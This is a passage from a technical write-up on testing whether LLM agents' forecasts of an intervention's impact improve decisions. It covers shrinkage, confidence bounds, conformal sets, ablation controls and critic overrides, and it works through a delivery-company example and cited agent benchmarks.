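Shrinking can change which candidate ranks first, but only if the errors differ in size. Suppose an LLM whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 forecasts 8 points for one candidate, and a simulator whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 forecasts 6 for another. After shrinking, the first is worth an expected 3.8 points and the second 5.2.

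When candidates share part of their error, the other forecasts carry information too. Hu and Tang give a formula for this case. With half the error variance shared and ten candidates, it becomes

```
expected reduction = 2 + 2/3 × (forecast - average of the ten)
                       + 2/13 × (average of the ten - 2)
```

A forecast of 8 suggests an actual impact of 6 points if the ten forecasts average 2, as expected. If they average 4, it suggests only 5, because a predictor whose forecasts are generally higher than expected is probably too optimistic.

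As Ben-Haim points out, the probabilities that go into such formulas are hard to know. A company can estimate them from past forecasts and results, but a poor estimate can do harm. Hu and Tang tried an acceptance rule that took its prior from pilot runs. It ended 2.1 points below keeping the best-scoring rewrite, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.06). It did clearly worse on math problems, where the prior came from a single run. Shrinking was much better at correcting reported gains. In a separate analysis with 16 questions, it reduced the average error in the winners' measured advantage from 5.0 points to 0.6.

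A second predictor adds new information, so the loop can accept candidates far more often than it does with shrinking, for a similar average result. This requires a second forecast for every candidate that passes the first.

If the loop keeps searching until both predictors' forecasts pass, as in the table, it accepts better interventions, but both forecasts are too high because the search selected on both. If the company instead runs the second predictor once, after the search, on the accepted candidate, the second forecast will average the true 4.2 points, and about 38% of those candidates will pass again. The single check is the better choice for a company that needs a forecast for its budget.

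Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, apply the same principle to reporting a tuned LLM system's performance. They fix the shortlist of candidates when the search ends. They then repeatedly split a separate set of test questions, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to measure the result.

Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 questions the loop hadn't used was enough to remove the average bias from its reported gain, and took about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points, an error as large as a typical gain. Using half of the existing questions to choose a rewrite and the other half to confirm it didn't improve the final result, probably because the scores from each half were noisier.

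The second predictor should also make different errors from the first. Two LLMs trained on similar text may both predict that fines will reduce late deliveries, so their agreement is weak evidence that fines work. A simulator and an estimate from past orders are a better pair.

**A lower confidence bound** subtracts a margin for error before comparing the forecast with the target. With an error of 2 points, a 90% bound subtracts 1.28 × 2 = 2.6, so a candidate needs a forecast of 7.6. The method penalizes uncertain predictions and doesn't require the company to know how good its proposer's ideas usually are.

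The bound is below the true reduction for 90% of all candidates, but only 58% of the accepted ones reach 5 points, because the forecasts for accepted candidates are often much too high. To be 90% sure that each accepted candidate reaches 5 points, the company would have to require a forecast of at least 11.6 points, which about one candidate in 3,000 would get.

At that point the agent should improve the predictor. With the error halved from 2 points to 1, a candidate needs a forecast of 5.75 points instead of 8 to have an expected impact of 5 points. The chance of finding such a candidate within ten attempts rises from 16% to 38%.

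Stopping after a fixed number of attempts does not improve the quality of what the loop accepts when the supply of ideas is steady. It helps when the proposer may have no good ideas. If every candidate is worthless and the target is 3, the loop accepts one 19% of the time within three attempts and 50% of the time within ten. However, the loop also misses good interventions it would have found later. The count has to include restarts, because a manager who reruns a failed ten-attempt search has made twenty attempts.

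### Conformal counterfactual generation

Conformal methods use past cases with known answers to decide how large a set of predictions must be to carry a guarantee. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, January 2026) applies these methods to an LLM agent that configures a 5G base station. The operator makes a request, and the agent changes the settings and reports how the network performed. The operator then asks what the agent would have reported if the request had been different, for instance with more users.

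The method uses abduction, action and prediction. It reuses the random numbers used to sample the LLM's original words and infers the network's hidden conditions from the observed results. It then runs the new request through a simulator under those conditions. Because the observed results don't fully determine the conditions, it repeats the process several times and collects a set of possible reports.

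Calibration sets thresholds for how good a report must be to enter the set, how similar it may be to reports already there, and when to stop generating.

1. The researchers take 150 requests for which they know the true answer, because they reran the network with the changed request and the same random seed.
2. For each combination of thresholds, they count the cases where the set contains no adequate report. An LLM judge decides what is adequate.
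3. They keep a combination only if so few failures would be unlikely with a true failure rate above the tolerance. For a tolerance of 10% and a 5% risk of error, a single combination could fail in at most 8 of the 150 cases. Testing several combinations requires a correction.
4. If no combination qualifies, the method abstains.

In this example, the method guarantees at least a 95% probability that calibration produces thresholds for which the set contains an adequate report in at least 90% of new cases.

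In the tests, the failure rate closely followed the chosen tolerance, and the method generated fewer unnecessary reports than drawing a fixed number each time. Abduction also improved single predictions, reducing the same simulator's average error in predicted throughput from 0.33 to 0.15. An LLM judge preferred the method's report to two alternatives in 92 of 100 cases.

However, the "real" network was a more detailed simulation, so the researchers could rerun it with the same seed. A delivery company can't rerun last December with an earlier cut-off, so it would have no such calibration cases. A later version of *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* adds tests on drone navigation.

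The guarantee also doesn't identify which report in the set is adequate. If a reevaluation loop picked the most favorable report and compared it with the target, the guarantee wouldn't cover that choice.

The 90% also may not hold for a candidate that a search has picked. It is an average over requests like those used for calibration, which GPT-4 wrote by changing one or two settings, without looking for good results. A search changes the mix of cases, as it did with the lower bound. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an example from drug discovery, where prediction sets were supposed to miss the truth 1% of the time. Among the compounds that looked promising because their set contained only "active", more than 30% of the sets were wrong.

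Jin and Ren calibrate only on past cases that the same rule would have selected. This restores the guarantee for selected candidates but leaves much less data. If the delivery company had 150 past interventions like those in the example, only about 22 would have had a forecast of at least 5.

The method also assumes that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This is reasonable for a fixed list of compounds but doubtful for a proposer that learns from each rejection, because its tenth proposal comes from a different process than its first.

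## Testing whether the prediction improves decisions

An acceptance rule limits the harm from bad forecasts, but a company also needs to know whether forecasting improves its decisions. Comparing the agent's results with and without the check measures the value of the whole check but doesn't show which part helped. The check adds extra text about each candidate, a reminder of facts the agent already had, more computation, and the prediction itself. If most of the improvement comes from the reminder, the company can drop the predictor and save its cost.

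### The comparisons a fair test needs

Suppose the delivery agent reads a short note about each candidate and then scores it. A fair test keeps the candidates and the scoring method fixed and changes only the note. For the earlier order cut-off, the (invented) notes might be:

| Note | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | The starting point |
| Text of equal length | "This is one of several options open to the company." | Whether any extra text helps |
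| A recalled fact | "Most late orders last month missed the last van." | Whether a reminder is enough |
| A prediction for the wrong candidate | "23% of orders would be late." (the forecast for reminders) | Whether the scorer uses the notes |
| The agent's own prediction | "19% of orders would be late." | Whether the prediction helps |
| The true result | "20% of orders were late." | How much a perfect prediction would help |

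If the agent's own prediction improves decisions no more than text of equal length does, its content adds nothing. If giving the scorer a prediction made for a different candidate doesn't make decisions worse, the predictions probably aren't affecting its scores, and a better predictor wouldn't help either. Researchers can supply the true result only where they can try every candidate, such as in a simulator.

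The version without a check should also get as much compute as the others. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) counts the model calls an agent needs to look one step ahead with five candidates: one to propose them, five to predict their results and one to choose. That is seven times as many as an ordinary agent makes. An ordinary agent given seven calls could take a majority vote or reason for longer, and might improve without predicting anything.

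### An early favorable result

WebDreamer, which imagines the result of each action and takes the one with the highest score, raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 26% to 37%. Online-Mind2Web consists of tasks on real websites, and Gu and colleagues used 100 of them. They also tried several predictors on two other benchmarks, while GPT-4o did the scoring:

| Predictor | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) |
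|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary agent) | 26.0% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.0% | 19.2% | 17.2% |
| Dreamer-7B | 35.0% | 24.0% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 31.0% | 18.3% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% |

The 11-point gain is large, but 100 tasks is a small sample. Treating the two runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about −2 to 24 points, though comparing them task by task would probably narrow it.

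Gu and colleagues tested whether the simulation mattered by removing it and having the scorer rate the actions alone. Most of the gain disappeared. But removing the simulation also removed all the text about each action, so the test doesn't show whether the gain came from the prediction or from the text reminding the scorer about the action.

The comparison between predictors is more informative. Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B after further training on 3.1 million records of what happened when a program clicked and typed on web pages. With the same scorer, this training raised success by 4 to 5 points on each benchmark. That suggests the content of the predictions matters, although Dreamer-7B's predictions are also shorter and the gain is only about 20 tasks in total.

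WebDreamer still beat the ordinary agent when it imagined two or three steps ahead, but by less than when it imagined only one. The LLM imagined useful next actions that weren't available on the page it had just predicted, so every path started to look promising.

### Single decisions in a simulated household

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* adds the missing controls. It studies self-simulation, where the same LLM predicts an action's result and then judges the action, as GPT-4o did in WebDreamer. The experiments use ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as putting a clean mug in a coffee machine.

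The researchers collected 1,590 decisions from 267 games. Each decision had four candidate actions: the one chosen by a planning program that knows where everything is, two others the agent could take, and one it couldn't take at that moment. The LLM rated each candidate from 1 to 9 after reading a note about it. A choice counted as correct if it led to the shortest remaining solution. Random choices would be correct about 26% of the time.

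| Note | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Text of equal length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| The action's purpose | 69.6% | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| Recalled observation | 64.3% | 85.3% | 84.8% |
| Self-simulation of the wrong candidate | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| Self-simulation | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| True next observation | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

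Giving the LLMs the true result raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, while self-simulation changed it by at most 1.2 points. The LLMs used the notes, since predictions for the wrong candidate lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points, but their own predictions gave them no useful new information.

A prediction can also make a decision worse. In one case, Llama-8B's agent was standing at a garbage can that held the CD it needed. Without notes, it gave taking the CD its highest score, 7.34, and gave going to the garbage can 6.82. It then predicted that if it went to the garbage can, where it already was, it would arrive and see the CD. This prediction raised the move's score to 7.47, so the agent chose it. The move does nothing in the game, and the true observation would have lowered the move's score to 5.04.

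Mistakes like this were common for Llama-8B, which predicted success for 86% of the actions that the agent couldn't carry out. Qwen-27B and Gemma-31B did so for about a quarter. But these larger models rarely chose impossible actions in the first place (in 3.7% and 2.6% of decisions), and they predicted an impossible action's failure more often when their scores had already ranked it last (more than 80% of the time, compared with 62% otherwise).

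The larger models mostly lacked knowledge of what was inside unopened cupboards and drawers. In the 572 decisions where the best action was to look somewhere new, giving them the true observation added 18 to 21 points. Reasoning could not reliably supply that information. A delivery agent has the same problem if it must predict how customers will react to a new cut-off and nobody has asked them.

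### Why a stronger model's predictions helped

Llama-8B improved by 5.0 points when it read predictions written by Qwen-27B, and the share of its chosen actions that were impossible fell from 20.7% to 12.5%. It improved by about as much, 5.2 points, when the game itself was used to correct its mistakes about which actions were possible.

Qwen-27B's predictions gave Llama-8B information it lacked. Gemma-31B could already identify which actions were possible about as well as Qwen-27B could, and Qwen-27B's predictions lowered Gemma-31B's accuracy by 1.0 point. Llama-8B's optimistic predictions lowered the accuracy of Qwen-27B by 3.3 points and Gemma-31B by 2.5.

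Asking each model to check an action's preconditions before predicting its result was much less useful. With this prompt, Llama-8B predicted success for only 32% of impossible actions, but it also predicted failure for a quarter of the possible ones, and its accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that giving a reevaluation loop's predictor better information than the proposer has would help more than prompting the proposer to be more careful.

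### Full games

Self-simulation looked much better over full games. The researchers ran the two larger models on 134 games with a limit of 40 steps. At each step, the agent sampled eight proposals, kept up to four different ones, scored them with notes and took the one with the highest score.

| Note | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no scoring | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| None, scores bare actions | 81.3% | 70.9% |
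| The action's purpose | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| Recalled observation | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| Self-simulation of the wrong candidate | 76.1% | Not tested |
| Self-simulation | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| True next observation | 88.8% | 77.6% |

Qwen-27B's success rate rose from 81.3% to 90.3% with self-simulation, about the same as with the true observations. But it also reached 87.3% with notes that contained no predictions, only reminders of what the agent had last seen at a location. The agent succeeded in four more games with self-simulation than with these reminders, which could easily be chance.

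Self-simulation can help over a whole game but not at a single decision because the agent has more to forget during a game. Half of the single decisions came within the first three steps, when there was little history to look back through. Later in a game, an agent may consider going back to a shelf it has already searched. A prediction of what it would see there often includes the fact that the shelf was empty, which the action "go to shelf 4" leaves out.

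In one game, Qwen-27B had to put a watch in a safe. Without notes, it searched shelves 1 to 12, tried two cabinets and the safe, then searched all twelve shelves again. With self-simulation, it looked in other places and finished in 16 steps. Across all games, return visits fell from 39% of moves between locations to 32% with self-simulation and 29% with recalled observations.

The predictions also contained reasonable guesses about where objects might be. When Qwen-27B followed a prediction that the object was in a new place, it found the object there 32% of the time, twice the usual rate for a first visit. But about two thirds of these predictions were wrong, so a company couldn't treat them as forecasts.

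For Gemma-31B, the apparent benefit of self-simulation depends on the baseline. Self-simulation raised success by 6 points compared with scoring bare actions, but scoring bare actions had lowered success by 6.7 points compared with the ordinary agent. Gemma-31B solved 103 games with self-simulation, and the ordinary agent solved 104. A test without the ordinary agent would have made self-simulation look useful, although it did not improve on that agent.

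The full games did not include a control in which the notes were neutral text of equal length. Neutral text made little difference to the single decisions above. But when Gemma-31B saw all four candidates together and named the best, its accuracy was 63.6% without notes, 70.3% with neutral text and 69.2% with self-simulation. Predictions for the wrong candidate can't replace this control in the full games, because they mislead the agent as well as adding text.

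The scorer also saw at most the last ten steps of a game. If the recalled observations came from further back, part of their benefit came from extra memory. The study used one simulated household with predictable rules and open models of at most 31 billion parameters. It tested predictions one step ahead, with one run of each game. Larger models or real websites could give different results.

Information from other sources can also make predictions redundant. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports that this happens when agents have tutorials. A delivery agent with a good dispatching manual might similarly gain little from predicting the results of possible interventions.

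### Agents with an exact copy of the environment

Qian and colleagues gave agents an exact copy of the environment to simulate actions in, so inaccurate predictions can't explain their results. The tasks were crossing a frozen grid without falling into a hole, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

| Agent | Success without the copy | Success with access | Tasks in which it used the copy |
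|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 gained overall. The reported rates imply 684 tasks per agent, so GPT-5's gain is about six tasks. GPT-5 did much better on the frozen grid (from 77% to 89%) and in Sokoban (from 6% to 14%), but slightly worse at navigation, the largest group of tasks. The frozen-grid gain may be partly luck, because GPT-5 solved about 8 more of the 64 games but used the copy in only 13 of the 64.

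Several agents seldom used the copy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest average use on these tasks, at 7%. The averages below 1% come from a separate set of image questions, where the tool was a video generator instead of an exact copy.

Llama-4-Maverick used the copy in almost every task and still had the largest loss. Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the failures and found that many agents repeated actions, kept replanning without making progress, or misread the simulated result. Agents also tended to use the copy to confirm one guess instead of comparing several.

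Tasks with more simulations had lower success rates, but this is weak evidence that simulating does harm. Agents may simulate more when a task is hard, just as the dispatchers expedited the orders most likely to be late. The experiment that forced every agent to simulate before acting avoids this confounding, and in it average success fell on all four tasks.

However, part of the loss may come from the rules of the test. In the published algorithm, each simulation uses up one of the agent's limited steps, so an agent that simulates every action could take only half as many real actions. A delivery company wouldn't have this problem, since it can run ten forecasts without using up a day of deliveries.

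In a reevaluation loop, the surrounding program runs the check, so the agent can't skip it or misread a 2-point impact as a success. But the agent can still propose the same idea again after a rejection.

### When better predictions change few actions

In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's accuracy with perfect predictions, noisy predictions and no predictions, counting an action as correct if it matched a reference action. Compared with having no predictions, perfect ones made the agent more accurate and noisy ones made it less accurate.

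Their own system, WorldEvolver, tries to keep bad predictions away from the agent:

1. The agent drafts an action.
2. An LLM predicts the result, using similar past actions and rules learned from earlier mistakes.
3. If the LLM gave its own words a high enough probability, the agent sees the prediction and can change the action. Otherwise, the agent sees nothing.
4. The agent acts, and the system stores what happened.

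The agent and the predictor were the same LLM, but the predictor also had records of real results. With Gemma-4-26B, WorldEvolver raised success by 1.5 to 7.8 points in all four combinations of environment and agent type. With GPT-5.4-mini, it raised success in two combinations and lowered it in the other two. The confidence intervals overlapped in every case, so none of these differences is clear on its own.

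Agents often did worse with either of two simpler predictors than with no predictor. In the worst case, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 50.0% to 30.6% when it was given predictions that could extend several steps ahead.

Better predictions didn't necessarily lead to more success on tasks. When Zhang and colleagues cleared WorldEvolver's memory before each sequence of actions in ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab, the share of exactly correct predictions fell from 52% to 21%. In a similar test of task success, clearing the memory before each task lowered success by only about 1 point. In that test, the memory lasted through all five attempts at each task, so the two results aren't fully comparable.

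A prediction can help only if it changes what the agent does. Gemma-4-26B changed its action after 5% to 17% of the predictions it received. In a reevaluation loop, a better prediction matters only if it changes which candidate passes or what the proposer suggests next. A company can count those changes before paying for a more accurate predictor.

### Reviewing a plan or predicting each step

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of checking a plan. Six LLMs wrote plans for 100 cooking tasks, and a program ran each plan in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects.

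The program detects immediate failures, such as trying to pick up an egg while holding a bowl, and latent failures, which don't stop the plan but spoil the result. For example, an agent might cut raw chicken and then slice salad vegetables on the same board, making the salad unsafe to eat.

In one version, the LLM wrote a complete plan and then reviewed it once with a checklist. In the other, the LLM was prompted to predict the effects of each step, check for problems and revise the step before writing it down. Lu and colleagues call this "counterfactual foresight", although the LLM predicts the effects of planned actions rather than how a past case might have gone differently.

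| Model | Plans with latent failures: no check / review / step by step | All failures per plan: no check / review / step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 / 14 / 17 | 2.86 / 1.62 / 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 / 16 / 20 | 3.70 / 2.16 / 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 / 29 / 24 | 2.47 / 3.01 / 1.45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 / 42 / 35 | 6.54 / 7.10 / 2.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 / 46 / 43 | 6.53 / 6.76 / 5.30 |
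| Qwen 3.5 27B | 46 / 39 / 37 | 6.15 / 5.72 / 5.44 |

Predicting each step led to the fewest failures per plan for all six models. But for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, a single review left fewer plans with latent failures. These differences of three and four plans could be due to chance.

The large gains for those two models are also hard to attribute to prediction. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort without a check and at high effort when it predicted each step, and Opus 4.6 used extended thinking only in the step-by-step version. Extra reasoning alone might have prevented many of the failures.

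The other four models kept the same settings, so their results are better evidence. DeepSeek V3.2's failures per plan fell by more than half. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5 27B improved only slightly, and nearly all of their plans still contained a failure.

The exact size of GPT-5.4's improvement is also uncertain. It is 1.48 fewer failures per plan in the significance test, but 2.05 fewer when calculated from the averages in the table.

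Lu and colleagues then tested the parts of the step-by-step prompt separately on GPT-5.4. Tracking the state of the kitchen reduced immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures unchanged at about 1.1. Safety checks alone halved latent failures to 0.55. The full prompt named hazards such as using one board for raw meat and vegetables, so a written list of known dangers probably accounted for much of the improvement. For a delivery company, such a list might include damaged parcels, overloaded vans and customers who stop ordering.

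Real feedback didn't prevent latent failures. An agent that saw the state of the kitchen after every step had almost no immediate failures (0.06 per plan), but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. Similarly, a delivery company that replans only when something visibly goes wrong could miss that an earlier cut-off was slowly driving customers away, because lateness would be falling every week.

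### What this implies for a loop with retries

Most of these agents choose among candidates or revise an action once. None requires an action to reach a target impact, and adding a target changes which errors matter. Suppose an LLM overestimates the impact of every delivery idea by 4 points. It still ranks the ideas correctly, so it would do well in a test like WebDreamer's. But in a loop with a 5-point target, the staff reminders (with a true impact of 2 points) pass with a forecast of 6, and the loop stops without considering the earlier cut-off.

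Retries make optimistic predictions more dangerous. Qwen-27B predicted success for 25% of impossible actions. If a proposer suggested only impossible actions and the errors were independent, at least one would pass the check within three attempts 58% of the time. Llama-8B predicted success for 86% of impossible actions, so the first one would usually pass. The self-simulation study couldn't measure the effect of retries because its agents always took the best-scoring action and never rejected them all.

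WorldEvolver comes closer to a loop because the agent can replace its draft action after seeing a prediction. But the agent then acts on the replacement without checking it first. The system predicts the replacement's result only to learn from the error afterward, so the experiment can't show whether rejecting the replacement and proposing a third action would help.

The success of recalled observations suggests starting with the record the loop already keeps of rejected candidates and causes of lateness. Using this record takes less work than self-simulation and may provide much of the same benefit. But it can't be used to determine the size of an effect nobody has measured, which the target requires.

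To test the whole loop, the company needs a simulator that can calculate the true impact of every intervention, as SimBank does for loans. The company should first give each version the same list of candidates to see whether the forecasts improve acceptance decisions. It should then run full loops, where each version's rejections affect what the proposer suggests next. Every version should have the same number of proposals and model calls, because more attempts can help even when the forecasts are worthless.

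The results for 100 simulated delivery problems might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Version | Recommendations that truly meet the target |
|---|---|
| First proposal, no check | 30 |
| Random rejections, as many as the LLM's forecasts cause | 33 |
| Recalled facts | 42 |
| Forecasts for the wrong candidates | 27 |
| The LLM's own forecasts | 44 |
| True impacts | 70 |

Recalled facts account for 12 of the gain of 14 from the first proposal to the LLM's forecasts. A company that compared only those two would credit the predictions with the whole gain. The remaining gap, from 44 to 70, is larger, and a predictor with new information could help close it.

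The test also needs enough problems to detect a difference between versions. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 44% requires about 180 problems per version. Detecting the difference between 42% and 44% requires nearly 10,000, though using the same problems for every version could reduce both numbers. The company should also record how often each version recommends an intervention that falls short and how often it recommends nothing, because those two outcomes have very different consequences.

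## Deciding when the check should override the agent

A check can raise the average result and still spoil recommendations that would have worked. If the predictor underestimates the earlier order cut-off, for example, the loop rejects a good idea and the agent may recommend a worse one. An override is any stopping, replacing or questioning of the agent's proposed action by a check. (Papers on agents often call this an "intervention", although it acts on the agent and not on the deliveries.)

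### Recoveries and disruptions

Suppose an agent attempts the same tasks with and without overrides. Let *p* be the share of tasks it fails without them. The recovery rate, *r*, is the share of those failures that become successes with overrides. The disruption rate, *d*, is the share of the successes that become failures. Then

```
change in success = p × r - (1 - p) × d
```

Overrides help when p × r is larger than (1 − p) × d. Collecting the terms in *p* gives p × (r + d) > d, or

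```
p > d / (r + d)
```

In an invented set of 100 delivery problems, the agent fails 30. Overrides recover 40% of those (12 problems) and disrupt 10% of the other 70 (7 problems), for a net gain of 5. At these rates, overrides break even when the agent fails 20% of problems, which is 0.1 / (0.4 + 0.1). If the company switches to a better model that fails only 10 problems, the same rates give 4 recoveries and 9 disruptions, for a net loss of 5.

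An accurate check can also do harm, because each rate depends on two things:

```
r = share of failing runs flagged    × chance that an override fixes one
d = share of successful runs flagged × chance that an override breaks one
```

Suppose a check flags 90% of failing runs and 10% of successful ones, and an override fixes 10% of the flagged failing runs but breaks 60% of the flagged successful ones. Overrides then fix 9% of all failing runs (*r*) and break 6% of all successful ones (*d*), so the agent's failure rate must exceed a threshold of 40% for overriding to help. If the agent fails 30% of its tasks, overriding would lower its success rate by 1.5 percentage points.

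### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found much larger losses. They trained a small LLM as a critic that reads an agent's run and predicts whether it will fail. On tasks outside its training data, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning there was a 94% chance that it gave a random step from a failing run a higher failure score than a random step from a successful one. Guessing would give 50%.

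When the critic put the probability of failure above 60%, the program used one of two overrides. "Rollback" undid the agent's last action and let it try again. "Append" left the action in place and added a warning that the action might lead to failure. The standard message included a request to reconsider but no explanation of what was wrong. The program could override the agent up to three times per task.

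HotPotQA consists of questions that require facts from several articles. These are the results with rollback, after the researchers adjusted the critic's probabilities to reduce overconfidence:

| Agent | Failure rate alone (*p*) | *r* | *d* | Threshold | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 29.7% | 15.8% | 9.0% | 36% | −1.6 points |
| Qwen-3-8B | 43.0% | 17.9% | 17.5% | 49% | −2.3 points |
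| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36.0% | 11.1% | 46.1% | 81% | −25.5 points |

The rates in the table are derived from the paper's estimate of how much success would rise if overrides reached only failing runs. That increase equals p × r. The paper's appendix also lists pooled counts for HotPotQA and a second benchmark, GAIA, but these don't fit the main results. For Qwen-3-8B, the appendix lists more recoveries (66) than disruptions (31), although the model's success fell on both benchmarks.

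The overrides helped slightly on ALFWorld, the simulated household, where the agents failed at least 84% of tasks without them. Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose the most, by 2.8 points, from 5.8% to 8.6%. The one-sided p-value was 0.014, but this was the best result of four versions, and the study could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more.

On HotPotQA, all the disruptions occurred on questions that the agent alone would have answered in its first step or two. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen-3-8B immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo", but after three overrides it replied with Chinese characters instead of the requested English term. MiniMax-M2.1 often ran out of steps, and its share of unanswered questions rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

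The critic also raised far too many alarms. In one run of 100 questions, it used all three overrides on 78, including at least 36 of the 58 that Qwen-3-8B alone had answered correctly. A high AUROC doesn't prevent this, because it measures how well the critic ranks steps, not how many cross the 60% line. Each step is also another chance for a false alarm. With a 10% chance per step, 41% of five-step runs would have at least one.

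Qwen-3-8B scored 57% alone and 51% when the critic could override it. Overriding at random moments at the same rate did almost as well as using the critic, scoring 49%. Allowing overrides only after step 5 raised the score to 53%, still below the agent's score alone. On ALFWorld, a similar rule with rollback reduced success from 5.8% to 4.3%.

Even a critic that flagged only failing runs would have gained just 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA, while always picking the better of two complete runs would have gained 7 to 11. A reevaluation loop can use the second approach because it checks a finished recommendation before anyone acts on it, so it can keep the original and compare it with the replacement.

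The same figures show a problem with measuring *r* and *d*. A second ordinary run of Qwen-3-8B correctly answered 11% of the questions after the first run had failed them, compared with only 7.7% for a run with overrides. Some "recoveries" and "disruptions" are therefore due to chance. On average, chance adds equally to both, so it doesn't bias the change in success. But it inflates both rates, which makes it risky to apply them to an agent with a different failure rate. Running the agent twice without overrides shows how much chance contributes.

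### What a 50-task pilot can show

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before using overrides. Their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen-3-8B used 50 tasks and found p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56:

```
threshold = 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56)      = 0.82
change    = 0.89 × 0.12 - 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045
```

The failure rate was above the threshold, so the pilot predicted a gain of about 4.5 points. The full test of 202 tasks also showed a gain, but it was smaller than predicted. The agent failed 94% of the time in the full test, more often than in the pilot. With that failure rate and the pilot's *r* and *d*, the formula predicts a gain of 8 points, almost three times the best gain in the full test.

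The estimate of *d* is the weakest because disruptions can be observed only in the few successful runs. The pilot's percentages are consistent with 150 runs (three per task) and 16 successes, 9 of which the overrides disrupted. That gives a 95% confidence interval for *d* of about 30% to 80%, and the true uncertainty is larger because repeated runs of the same task resemble each other. The percentages also imply 16 recoveries. If overrides made no difference on average, a split between recoveries and disruptions at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would still occur 23% of the time.

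If a company ran 50 tasks, once with the check and once without it, and found the same rates, the interval for the change in success would be about −7 to 16 points. The company would need around 640 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 4.5 points. A loss like MiniMax-M2.1's is much easier to detect, since 50 tasks would give an interval of about −40 to −11 points. A small pilot can therefore rule out a very harmful check but can't establish that a check helps slightly.

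### Randomizing the review of each action

A pilot like this gives one average for all overrides. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured which actions are worth reviewing. Its main test used τ-bench Retail, where an agent serves simulated customers by calling tools, such as one that cancels an order. Whenever the agent proposed a call, the program sent it to a reviewer with 50% probability and otherwise executed it directly.

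The agents were GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, and the reviewer was a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna. The reviewer saw the store's policy, the conversation and the proposed call, but couldn't search the customer database. It could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer.

The coin flip prevents the confounding that would arise if the reviewer picked the riskiest calls. Each run contains several coin flips, so the 2,280 runs per agent provide evidence about many kinds of call.

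The researchers estimated the effect of reviewing one kind of call by comparing final success after reviewed and unreviewed calls of that kind. Whether later calls were reviewed still depended on the coin. They used the same doubly robust formula as the engine-repair agent, with *e* equal to 0.5. Because the coin fixes *e*, a poor outcome model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

A company would also want to know what happens if it reviews every cancellation and nothing else. Few runs follow that rule exactly, so the researchers adjusted the outcome of every run:

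```
value of a rule = average over runs of
    outcome + sum over calls of (rule - coin) × effect
```

Here "rule" and "coin" are 1 for a review and 0 for none, and "effect" is the estimated effect of reviewing that call if later reviews follow the rule. Suppose a failed run contained an unreviewed cancellation and a reviewed address change, with invented effects of 0.08 and 0.03. For the rule "review only cancellations", the adjusted outcome is 0 + 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05. Subtracting the value of never reviewing gives the rule's gain. The method needs a model of how the effect varies with the call and the history, and a wrong model can bias the result.

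The researchers tested nine such rules with GPT-5 nano, each covering one group of tools, and estimated a positive gain for all nine. They then ran each rule directly in 456 new runs. All nine direct estimates were also positive, and eight fell inside the model's 95% intervals. However, all nine gains are measured against success without any review, so an error in that baseline would shift them all in the same direction.

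The effect of reviewing some calls differed from the average. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that only looked up information had almost no effect on average, but reviewing lookups of a customer's account details helped.

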